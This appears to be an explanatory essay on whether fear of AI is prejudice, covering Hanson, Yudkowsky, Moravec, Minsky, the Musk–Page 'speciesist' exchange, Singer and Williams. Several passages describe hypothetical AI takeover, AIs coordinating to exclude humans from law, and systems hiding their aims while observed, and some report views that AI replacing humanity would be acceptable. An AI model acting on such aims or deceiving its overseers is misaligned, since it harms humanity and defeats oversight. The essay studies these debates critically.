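# The charge that fear of AI is prejudice against descendants and outsiders

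## What the charge says and how to tell a prejudice from a reason

Many researchers and writers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and do great harm, perhaps even kill everyone. Some critics answer that this fear is a form of prejudice. They say that people who dread AI systems with different values are making the same mistake as people who resent the young and the foreign for being different. Values have always changed from one generation to the next. Our distant descendants would disagree with us about a great deal even if nobody ever built an AI, and few people take that as a reason to prevent their birth or control their minds. The critics add that AI systems will grow out of human culture and so are offspring of a kind. Anyone who accepts different values in human descendants but fears them in AI therefore needs to explain why.

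"Values" in this dispute means whatever a person, a culture or a machine treats as worth pursuing for its own sake. A pianist who plays even when nobody is listening values music in this sense, which may not be true of one who plays only for the fee.

The charge's best-known advocate is Robin Hanson, an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He is a pioneer of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that he was a professional AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and that the current conversation about AI feels quite different from the one he remembers.

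### The fear that Hanson attacks

People who worry about AI risk argue that developers may build systems far more capable than people before they know how to set those systems' goals. A system with goals unlike ours would be dangerous if it sought resources or freedom of action that people also want and was strong enough to take them, even if it hated no one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hanson treats as the leading figure on this side, holds that under present conditions the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone on Earth dies. Others have taken more moderate positions. In 2023 a petition for a six-month pause in AI research drew ten thousand signatures, and a separate statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

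People who worry about AI want "alignment", which means that an AI system pursues what its makers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. A house-sitter who turns off the water when a pipe bursts is aligned with the owner in this sense, even if the owner's list mentions only the plants. But in the same Quillette essay, Hanson takes "aligned" to mean permanently enslaved or mind-controlled. Much of the disagreement is about which description fits.

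Two further terms describe how bad the feared outcome is supposed to be. "Foom" is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else combined. "Total value loss" is a future that contains almost nothing present people would value, even after full reflection. It is worse than heirs repainting the family house and selling the piano, which may dismay their grandparents but still leaves them something to like.

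The words "after full reflection" matter in that definition because people often recoil from things they would accept if they understood them. "Endorsement on reflection" is the approval a person would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. A patient may hate the idea of an operation, then ask for it after learning what the illness does if untreated. Whether a future is bad or merely unfamiliar depends partly on whether we go by people's first reaction or their judgment after reflection.

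### Three accusations that critics run together

Calling the fear of AI a prejudice can mean at least three things, and a person might be guilty of one but not the others.

One accusation is bias against later generations. It starts from "value drift", a change in values over time from any cause, in people, cultures or machines. An unmarried couple sharing a flat would have scandalised many people's great-grandparents but hardly interests people now. Critics object to resenting later generations for such changes and wishing one could have stopped them. Hanson applies this to machines by defining descendants broadly. In his contribution to *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), a collection of short essays by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, he counts as "genes" anything that codes for features that creatures pass on, in DNA or in culture. A "descendant" is then any later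 thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that can pass the resemblance on. A recipe copied from a grandmother's card meets the definition, since the next cook can copy it too. AI systems that pick up humour, law or music from us would also meet it, so Hanson borrows an older phrase and calls them "mind children", meaning offspring that inherit culture and thought. A teacher with no family whose pupils reason as she did has mind children in much the same way.

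A different accusation concerns foreigners. Hanson's word is "othering", which means marking out a group as dangerously different in order to unite against it. Residents who agree not to hire or befriend anyone from the new estate across the road are othering the newcomers. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette in April 2023, he describes othering as a united front in which one side refuses to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with the other as its members do among themselves. He thinks this is usually a mistake, because over the last few centuries people have mostly gained more by drawing enemies into trade than by isolating or destroying them. He also complains that people now compare future AIs to an invasion from space. The title of the historian Niall Ferguson's *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* fits that complaint, but the analogy Ferguson calls obvious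 is with nuclear and biological weapons, which people don't fear for being foreign.

Another form of the charge is bias against minds without flesh. In the April essay, Hanson writes that some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and he distinguishes this recoil from the fear of change. The nearest established term is "speciesism", which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. A standard example is a man who would never kick a dog but shrugs at the same pain in a pig because it is a pig. Philosophers disagree about whether favouring humans is a prejudice of this sort. This accusation applies to fewer people than the other two. Someone may fear an AI system because of its goals and be just as afraid of a human who had them, so the fear isn't about what the system is made of.

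The accusations about descendants and about foreigners are hard to combine, because they recommend different treatment for different reasons. In the 2024 collection by Brin and colleagues, Hanson contrasts two evolved attitudes: rivalry toward those who exist alongside us and compete for mates, allies or resources, and nurture toward those who come after us and carry our genes, which makes us tolerant even when they differ from us and win conflicts with us. On his account, suspicion of strangers is a normal response to real competitors, and people who fear AI mistake a descendant for a rival. The April essay objects to the united front itself, whoever it is directed against. A defence against one accusation may therefore not answer the other. For instance, showing that AI systems are not our children does not show that we should refuse to deal with them.

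A broader accusation underlies all three: "partiality", which means favouring one side of a difference because it is one's own. In *Partiality*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson describes it as a departure from efficiency or self-interest to favour one's own gender, race, age or nation. A manager who hires the weaker of two applicants because she grew up in his town is partial. So is a parent who cheers for the worse football team because her son plays in it, but hardly anyone would call her prejudiced. Partiality gradually becomes prejudice somewhere between those two cases, and people who agree about both may still disagree about where.

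Two other terms in the wider argument are easy to confuse with the charge itself. "Cultural drift", in Hanson's later writing, is change in a culture's values that no selection pressure corrects, so that the culture may become worse at surviving. A restaurant with no nearby competitor, for example, can change its menu on the cook's whims for years and then fail when a rival opens. "Successionism" is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity in controlling the future. Someone can think the fear of AI is prejudiced without holding this view. The podcast The Trajectory interviewed Hanson about cultural drift in a series called "Worthy Successor", which is about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future.

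### Three tests

*Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) starts from the observation that discriminating, in the generic sense, only means differentiating, which wrongs nobody. For an attitude to be wrong, it must have some further fault, and the literature on prejudice and discrimination suggests three tests for whether it does.

The relevance test is whether the attitude rests on a difference that matters. In *Discrimination*, his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sangiuliano describes a restaurant owner who wants to make money and turns away a customer for being a Scorpio. Star signs have no bearing on whether people pay their bills. But relevance depends on the purpose. Sangiuliano also describes an owner whose racist customers would leave if he hired staff of a certain race. Race then affects his profits, yet refusing to hire still looks like discrimination.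 Nor is relying on something irrelevant always discrimination, since an employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin discriminates against no one. So the test needs a stated purpose that is itself justifiable. Applying it to AI means identifying which difference the fearful person is relying on (material, origin, goals or power) and what that difference is supposed to predict.

Under the evidence test, a belief about a group is prejudiced if someone holds it against the evidence. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whose 1954 definition Sibley and Barlow quote, called prejudice "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". The word "inflexible" is important because, as Vinten (2025) explains in *On Prejudice*, Allport counted a premature, mistaken judgement as prejudice only if new knowledge could not change it. Philosophers use the example of Solomon, a boy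 in an isolated farming village who believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thought. Everyone around him agrees, and he has never met a counterexample. On the standard view, he is mistaken at this stage but not prejudiced. He becomes prejudiced if he goes to university, studies beside women who are plainly good at abstract thought, and still does not change his mind.

In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby argues that a person can hold a prejudice without mishandling any evidence. A stereotype is seldom the belief that every member of a group has some trait. It is more like "ducks lay eggs", which people accept even though half of all ducks never lay one. Solomon can believe that women are less able on average, but that some are brilliant and a university is where he would meet them. He then expects the encounters that were supposed to refute his stereotype. Vinten defends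 the standard account and notes Begby's concession that enough such encounters would eventually oblige Solomon to give up the stereotype.

Solomon's predicament has a close parallel with AI. Someone convinced that capable systems will hide their aims expects them to behave well under observation, so good behaviour does little to reassure him, while someone convinced that such systems are harmless can blame every bad episode on a fault in the set-up. Both may be reasoning correctly from their starting beliefs. Applying the evidence test fairly means asking each of them in advance what observation would change his mind, and then checking whether anyone has made it. Hanson's 2023 claim that no one had yet seen AIs develop substantially hostile intentions suits this test, because later observations could confirm or overturn it.

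The double-standard test is whether someone applies to one group a standard that he does not apply to another. An employer who fires women for lateness but overlooks it in men fails this test. The comparison can also be hypothetical. If every employee is a woman and the employer fires one for being a woman, Sangiuliano notes, we can still ask what would have happened had she been a man. We can test fear of AI in the same way, by imagining human beings with the same powers and aims. Hanson makes a similar comparison in the April Quillette essay. He points out that working adults could band together today, kill the retired and take their property. We do not demand proof that they never will, and rely mainly on law, social disapproval and each plotter's fear of being the next victim to prevent it. Some people reply that ordinary conscience also restrains workers and that an AI might have none.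 If they are right, they are applying one standard to two different cases. If Hanson is right that conscience does little to restrain workers, the charge of a double standard becomes much harder to answer.

A fear can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a woman refuses to let her nineteen-year-old grandson drive her to the shops because young drivers have more accidents. She passes the relevance test because inexperience affects safety. She also passes the evidence test because the records support her, and she would change her mind if they stopped doing so. But she rides every Sunday with her eighty-six-year-old brother, who sees badly and has recently hit two gateposts, so she is holding her grandson to a stricter standard than a man of her own generation. Her grandson can fairly complain about this, but his complaint doesn't show that he is a safe driver, and she could be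 consistent by riding with both of them or with neither.

### Where a fear comes from

Hanson also offers an explanation of why people fear AI. In his blog post *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, he proposes that humans evolved to be warier of things the more they differ from what is familiar, especially strange creatures with power. He grants that this rule often makes sense, since we are bad at predicting what we understand poorly. But he argues that our ancestors had few chances to help or harm descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, so evolution never gave us a matching habit of favouring distant and peculiar offspring. He thinks the rule misfires when people hear about powerful, alien AI, because they have no such habit to balance their wariness.

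Even a correct account of how people came to hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the genetic fallacy, which the chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes as drawing a conclusion solely from a claim's origin. Yudkowsky wrote an essay called *The Genetic Fallacy* years before he became Hanson's main target in this dispute. His example is the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. A dream is a poor source of chemical knowledge, but later experiments confirmed the structure. Instincts can also be right, since a hiker's fear of heights may come entirely from evolution when the cliff in front of her is dangerous.

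Yudkowsky argues that when there is no clear evidence, we have to consider where an idea came from, and we are right to trust a good expert over a bad one. Discovering that a belief came from an unreliable source is a reason to re-examine it carefully, but it doesn't justify adopting the opposite belief. When technical arguments are available, they take priority over guesses about the motives of the people who make them. This rule protects Hanson as much as his opponents. Anyone could invent a story about why an economist who likes growth and new technology would find the fear of AI irrational, but that story wouldn't be evidence about whether he is right.

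The instinct story therefore gives people who fear AI a reason to recheck their arguments, but it doesn't show whether those arguments are wrong. Hanson half concedes this in his post when he imagines a reader who doesn't care what evolution wants and only wishes to do what is right. He answers that few moral thinkers would put raw fear of the other first when the other's only crime is that it might someday be different. That answer has force against someone whose only case is raw fear. Someone who gives reasons for expecting harm is owed a reply to those reasons, and Hanson does offer one, starting with the claim that our human descendants will not share our values either.

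## 1950 to 2009: machines as mind children, and the first dispute over what the future should inherit

The comparison between building a machine and having a child is older than the argument about AI risk. The mathematician Alan Turing made it in passing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed testing whether a machine's typed answers could pass for a person's. He was answering the religious objection that only beings with souls can think. Turing replied that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do by having children.

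The next objection on his list, which Turing calls "heads in the sand", is closer to the present dispute. It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He suspected that this argument affects most people who consider the matter, especially intellectuals, because they prize thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument too weak to need refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls.

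Turing's joke is fair against the argument he stated, which wrongly treats dreading something as a reason to disbelieve in it. People who now worry about AI reason in the other direction. They fear powerful machines because they believe such machines are possible. Turing took that worry more seriously. In one BBC talk in 1951 he called the threat from intelligent machines remote but not astronomically remote, and in another he said machines would probably not take long to outstrip us.

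The 1950 paper also contains an early version of the comparison with foreigners. Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but he added that not sharing such pleasures would make it harder for a person and a machine to be friends in the way that two white men or two black men might be. He did not ask whether anyone should remove this barrier.

### What Moravec and Minsky thought would be inherited

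Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the comparison into a forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He distinguished what people inherit through their genes from what they inherit through culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depended on living people, but Moravec expected machines to maintain more and more of it. Once machines could repair, reproduce and improve themselves, they would pass culture directly from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a genetic takeover and said that human DNA would then no longer have a role.

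Moravec wrote frankly of a future in which the human race had been "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he was not warning against it. A description of the book carried by the Social Science Research Council calls the postbiological future he imagined wonderful, and says he invited readers to think about how their own minds might take part in it. The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser summed up this attitude in the title of his review, *No Loyalty to DNA*. He described Moravec as predicting a split in the tree of life deeper than the one between plants and animals, with organic life on one side and inorganic life on the other.

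Moravec also saw a way individuals might survive. He regretted that much of what our minds gather dies with us, while our genes usually live on in new combinations in our relatives. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes the remedy as a software copy of a person's consciousness, which could travel at the speed of light into a mechanical body on another planet. But Moravec held that any mind hoping to be immortal must keep adapting internally, whether it began as a human or a machine. After ten thousand years of this, a person might have as little in common with his former self as a remote descendant would.

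Moravec wrote much more about machines inheriting abilities than about them inheriting values. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he drew a loose parallel between robots and animal evolution. He compared the best computer-controlled robots of the time to simple invertebrates, thought reptile-like movement and perception possible within the decade, and expected robots that learn like mammals over the next half century. Even if he was right about abilities, the parallel does not imply that robots that learn like mammals will also care for their young as mammals do.

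Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion by a more gradual route. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) started from ageing. Doctors already replaced some worn-out organs, and Minsky expected engineers to learn to replace the rest, then attach new devices to the brain, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes, and eventually replace the brain itself. He argued that it would be enough to copy what each part of a brain does to the others, because each part has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside the smaller parts it depends on.

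Minsky thought a mind's learned content was surprisingly small. Experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research suggested that people cannot take in and later remember more than about two bits a second for long. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would add up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held in 1994.

If people become machines one part at a time, there is no moment at which one group replaces another. Minsky therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and he preferred Moravec's phrase "mind-children". But his essay also covers new minds that did not begin as people. The clear claim of a woman who replaces her failing memory with a device to be the same person afterwards does not extend to a mind built from scratch. Minsky asked what these new minds should know, how many there should be and who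 should decide their attributes, and he thought no popular ethical system could cope with such questions.

Some people also told Minsky that the old must die so that the young can weed out their worn-out ideas. He feared that humans were nearing the limits of their intelligence, in which case new generations of humans would still be cut off from larger ideas. He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, but that they will be our children, and that our job is to make sure evolution's long work does not end in "meaningless waste". The phrase implies that some inheritances would be worthless, but Minsky did not explain how to tell which.

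### Hanson and Yudkowsky on heritage

That question came up directly in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. They had spent weeks arguing about how likely foom was. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and their comments on each other's. On 9 December Hanson tried to find the source of the disagreement in a post called *Two Visions of Heritage*.

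Hanson used "heritage" to mean all the innovations stored in cells, in human minds and in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition had produced most of them gradually, and they included beliefs and values as well as know-how. People rely on the newer innovations where they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson thought that within a century we might become "ems", emulations of particular human brains running on computers. Later, someone might make AI systems by moving the contents of minds into new designs. Values would keep changing. He wanted to pass on the accumulated stock of innovations, and he thought the main task was to avoid disasters that would destroy it.

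He expected some people alive today to survive as "ancients" on the margins of this world. He thought future beings would not honour a legal system that gave the ancients most of the income, but would probably respect limited rights to things like land or sunlight, because they would need such rights to keep the peace among themselves. A tiny share of the enormous economy would give the ancients plenty to live on.

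Hanson contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's vision, in which a small team of geniuses builds an AI that grows to rule the world and reinvents everything from scratch, so that what survives of the past depends on what the team told it to love. Yudkowsky replied that this was not even a poor representation of his views. Two days later he wrote that a good AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection and adopt whatever had the most coherent support, rather than carry its programmers' personal values. He expected a careless team to produce a system whose values drifted while it improved itself and then froze for ever, whereas ordinary change between generations at least leaves later generations free to change course.

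Hanson was not persuaded by the appeal to everyone's considered wishes. He said that wanting an AI to follow such a process is still a preference, and that many people would regard the attempt to put it in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares also acts on a preference, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. Yudkowsky is right about that difference, but Hanson's objection also concerns who does the dividing, and people may reasonably object to a stranger dividing their pie, even fairly.

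The exchange most relevant to the charge of prejudice took place in the comments on Hanson's post. Yudkowsky asked him to name a change in values he would consider a disaster. He then asked what good thing Hanson expected the future to contain even if almost nobody in it valued it for its own sake. Yudkowsky argued that if the answer was "nothing", we should take almost any risk to prevent such a future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change in values, he said that ems might be only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them were still alive. He could see why, and it did not seem terrible to him.

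The em scenario is a good example of a change that sounds appalling at first but much less so after some thought. It does not answer Yudkowsky's question, because the ems still enjoy things and care about one another's survival. Hanson had not yet accused Yudkowsky of bias against descendants. A few days later he said he approved of Yudkowsky's working on the problem, and objected only that people who overrated the chance of a sudden takeover would neglect other important scenarios.

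### Why one missing value might matter so much

The following month, Yudkowsky (2009) gave his own answer in *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that any future not shaped by goals inherited in reliable detail from human morals, and from the standards by which people revise them, "will contain almost nothing of worth". He also raised the charge of prejudice himself, through an imagined opponent who finds this view provincial, looks forward to a galaxy full of strange beings with interests of their own, and says he is "not so bigoted" as Yudkowsky.

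He replied that he would welcome such a galaxy. If things went well, he expected the future to hold beings who look nothing like us and pursue pleasures we could never understand. But he feared a future with nobody in it worth welcoming.

Human value has many parts, and Yudkowsky thought that evolution produced them by accident. Curiosity, for example, helped our ancestors survive and have children. Evolution gave them curiosity itself rather than the goal of having as many children as possible, so people still feel curious when it does nothing for their survival. A mind with a different history need not value the same things. If it is powerful and pursues its goals single-mindedly, it will give no weight to anything those goals leave out. If they leave out something important enough, the result may be worthless even though everything else is right.

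Boredom is his main example. Any agent that wants good results has to divide its time between trying new options (exploring) and using the best one it has found (exploiting). Suppose a machine has a million hours to fill and a thousand kinds of experience to choose from. It can try each kind for an hour, then repeat the best one for the remaining 999,000 hours without conflicting with any of its goals. A person would want to move on, even to something slightly less good, because people want novelty for its own sake.

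Saying what that want consists of takes some precision. *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, a summary of another of Yudkowsky's essays, explains that we do not want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but we do want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game over and over, and that changing the colour of a few pixels should not make it count as a different level. A machine designed only to avoid repetition could stop doing things that are worth repeating, or could treat trivial changes as new.

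One objection is that any capable mind would get bored, because boredom is useful. A machine that mines gold, for example, has to look for new deposits when the old ones run out. Yudkowsky anticipated this and answered that useful exploration stops when it no longer helps the machine reach its goal. The objection still has some force, since exploration might stay useful for a very long time in a large enough world. But the machine would vary only its methods, such as the drills it uses, and would not want new experiences for their own sake.

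Other critics could reject the verdict on the repeated moment. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, and that each hour of it counts equally, should welcome a universe that repeats the best hour forever. Yudkowsky's other cases meet similar disagreement. One is a mind that feels as if it has made discoveries and helped its friends but has done neither. Another is a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible. The examples show that there can be a value some people consider essential, but not how many such values there are. Yudkowsky referred readers to three-quarters of his earlier posts for the full defence.

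### Averages and products

How much a future loses when one component of value is missing depends on how the components combine. Suppose there are ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and nine score 1 while the other scores 0. If the future's value is the average of the scores, it falls from 1 to 0.9, which is a bearable loss. If its value is the product of the scores, it falls to 0.

Yudkowsky says that some single losses would destroy all value and that others would not. The pure product fits this less well than a mixed rule, in which one component, say consciousness, multiplies the average of the other nine.

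| What changes | Average | Product | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the other nine components falls to 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Consciousness falls to 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten fall to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The bottom row is awkward for anyone who fears AI but is relaxed about human descendants. Under the product rule, ten small changes that might accumulate over a few centuries destroy about two-thirds of the value, even without AI. The rule that makes AI look most dangerous therefore makes ordinary value drift look dangerous too, and anyone who applies it only to machines fails the double-standard test. Under the average rule, both look tolerable. The mixed rule allows much more worry about AI than about human descendants, but only if AI systems are more likely to lack the components that multiply.

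Yudkowsky himself suggested that the essential components may be few. In *In Praise of Boredom* he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list and said that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He added that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that the future inherit human morals in detail, since those aliens would have inherited nothing from us. Perhaps a friendly neighbour needs less in common with us than a mind that controls everything does. If so, much of the danger comes from concentrated power, because when many agents share the future, some may hold a value that another lacks.

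More recent work questions whether futures divide neatly into good and worthless ones. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, allows that an AI might create a future of almost no value and still preserve humans, much as we preserve giant pandas. But it questions caring only about such drastic losses when smaller improvements to the long-run future might be worth more. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers a case where humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving future is only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing every threat to survival would gain 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making surviving futures as good as possible would gain 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent.

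The result depends heavily on that 10 per cent, which nobody can measure. If it is anywhere near right, a future can avoid every recognised catastrophe, stay under human control and still lose most of what it might have had. This weakens the idea that our own descendants are a safe default, but it gives no reason to think that AI systems would do better.

### Hanson's preference for law

Hanson (2009) argued later that year, in *Prefer Law to Values*, that people were asking the wrong question about machines. He began by describing how he had asked a class of undergraduates what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. Hanson winced and made the complaint about prejudice himself, concluding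 that feeling against robots was even stronger than feeling against immigrants.

The experts Hanson met at a workshop that week were more generous, and most would accept robots with vast abilities. But they thought it very important for robots to have the right values, and Hanson disagreed. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most, he argued, would look for a place where their skills were worth something, goods were cheap and nobody would rob or kill them, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' opinions. He conceded small exceptions, such as preferring neighbours who stay off your favourite hiking trail and share your taste in food.

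By the same reasoning, as long as robots were not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be productive partners who settled disputes by law. Once they were far ahead, we would be like retired people choosing where to live, with few skills to sell but property to protect. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with us, our savings could buy a comfortable place from which to watch their strange world.

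One reader commented on the post to ask why engineers who can build robots to value obeying the law should not give them other good values too. Hanson's scheme does need robots to have some values, since they must be "law-abiding enough", but it needs fewer of them. That is an advantage if people can agree on laws more easily than on what makes life worth living. Another reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt that law would stop them when he argued in the 2008 debate that AI systems would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems.

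Even if the law continued to protect humans, it would secure only part of what Yudkowsky wanted. Robots that felt nothing and made only paperclips might respect human property rights for a million years. The retired humans would be safe and comfortable, but almost everything they didn't own would be worthless by their standards. Hanson could reply that people have never had a right to decide what others do with their own property, whether those others are machines or their own great-grandchildren.

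## 2006 to 2018: whether loyalty to humanity is a prejudice

Hanson's students thought that a man who became a robot should lose every human privilege. Many philosophers would call that attitude speciesism, a word now familiar in arguments about AI largely because of a quarrel between two businessmen.

### What Page is supposed to have said to Musk

In July 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, argued with Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Metz, Weise and colleagues described the argument, which took place at Musk's 44th birthday party, in *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times article. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines. He thought many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page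 finally called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life forms of the future.

The reporters spoke to more than eighty people, including two who had been at the party, so their account probably doesn't depend on Musk alone. Other versions rely more on him, and the details vary. According to Fortune (2023), Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013. *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* (Fox Business) retells a passage from the book in which Musk warns that AI systems might replace people entirely and Page asks why that would matter.

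Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. In a longer extract in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

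This testimony shows that Musk stands by his story but doesn't independently confirm it. No public account from Page is known, and Musk had a legal interest in presenting OpenAI as a charity founded to counter Google. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, not what Page said. The insult is fairly well supported, but the claim that Page was calm about human extinction rests on Musk's word.

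The insult doesn't answer Musk's prediction. Someone can expect a bear to attack a campsite without being prejudiced against bears, and Musk could expect machines to kill people without ranking people above machines. But he also testified that he cares more about humans than about AI, and philosophers disagree about whether that preference needs a defence.

### Singer on equal interests

Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in the 1970s and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts. Singer was writing about animals, but he began with human equality. He argued that people differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, so if their equality depended on being the same in these respects, new psychological tests might refute it. He concluded that "equality is a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact", as quoted in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*.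 He meant that we should give the same weight to comparable interests, whoever has them.

Singer saw no reason to limit this rule to our own species. If lesser ability doesn't justify caring less about a person's pain, it doesn't justify caring less about a pig's. For Singer, the pig only has to be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests. Giving those interests equal weight doesn't mean treating the pig like a person, since a pig has no interest in learning to read.

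If an AI system could suffer, Singer's rule would also forbid us to ignore its pain merely because it runs on silicon. But anyone who followed the rule would have to count the interest that billions of humans have in staying alive before calling their extinction fine. Singer's argument therefore gives little support to the remark that Musk attributes to Page, even though Singer made the word "speciesism" famous.

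### Williams and the aliens

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended siding with humans in his lecture "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006. In his own description of the lecture, preserved in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that people who liken this outlook to racism are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) reconstructs Williams's reasoning. Williams agreed that human beings have no special importance from a cosmic point of view, because he thought there was no such point of view. Humans matter more to us, and he thought that was enough. His opponents want to replace "human" with criteria they consider better, such as being rational or able to suffer. Williams asked why they chose those. If the answer is that we care about these qualities, then being human has the same standing, because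 we care about that too. If the answer is that these qualities are simply better, his opponents must think they are "being cheered on by the universe".

Williams noticed that racists who try to justify themselves usually appeal to something besides race, such as a false claim about intelligence. People who favour humans seldom do anything similar, because they already count "it's a human being" as a reason. He admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

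Many of Williams's opponents appeal to an impartial observer who takes everyone's experience into account. Williams thought they had not imagined this figure seriously, because someone who took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer objected that his observer counts happiness as well as suffering. Grau answers that nobody in such torment would find much consolation in the happiness. Singer's argument seems stronger, because the observer has to weigh experiences, not undergo them.

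In Williams's best-known example, aliens who are wiser and better than we are come to Earth. They conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In a harsher version, they decide to remove us altogether. Williams thought only one question would then be left: "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He suspected that people who value only rationality or goodness would have to collaborate with the aliens, who have more of both. He compared those who resisted to a people defending its culture against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it.

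The comparison with cultural loyalty is risky because people have done terrible things in the name of such loyalties, which Williams acknowledged are often accompanied by lies and violence. His defence works best if loyalty has limits. If two children are drowning, a father may rescue his own daughter first, but he may not push the other child under to make room in the boat. By the same reasoning, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to be ruled or replaced, but not tormenting a harmless machine. Williams thought people already have good reasons to extend their sympathy to animals.

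Williams's example also leaves open what we should think about our own descendants. A nation can resist an occupier who bans its language, yet accept that its grandchildren will speak a different one because they prefer it. The language may die out either way, but only the occupier forces the change on people who object. Williams gives us a reason to resist forced changes. Whether AI would change our culture as an occupier does or as grandchildren do is a separate question.

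### Savulescu's reply

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu answered Williams in a 2010 essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" He argued that being human is only a matter of chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and that neither has moral importance. He asked readers to suppose that half the people around them turned out to be made of silicon instead of carbon, and suggested that most of us probably wouldn't think less of those neighbours. Savulescu concluded that we value others for the characteristics that make someone a person, such as consciousness and rationality. He thought hospital practice supported this, because doctors sometimes disconnect the feeding tubes of patients who will never regain those characteristics.

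Savulescu also denied that Williams's humanism differs very deeply from racism. A racist could drop the bad science and treat race as a reason in itself, just as Williams's humanist treats humanity. Grau replied that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, not how they must work. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's objection. If being "one of us" is reason enough to favor humans, we need some other explanation of why it isn't reason enough for a racist to favor his own race.

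Grau has a better answer about the silicon neighbours. He argues that our everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics, so people who had lived among us all along would still count as human in that sense, whatever they were made of. He adds that not all our practices support Savulescu's view, since we refuse to eat our dead even though corpses are neither conscious nor rational.

Grau's answer defends loyalty to humanity against the complaint about chromosomes, but it makes it less certain who belongs. If silicon neighbours belong because they share our life, a machine that grew up among people and shared their life might one day belong too. A follower of Williams would then have no reason in principle to reject Moravec's mind children, though he would want more than ancestry to connect them to us.

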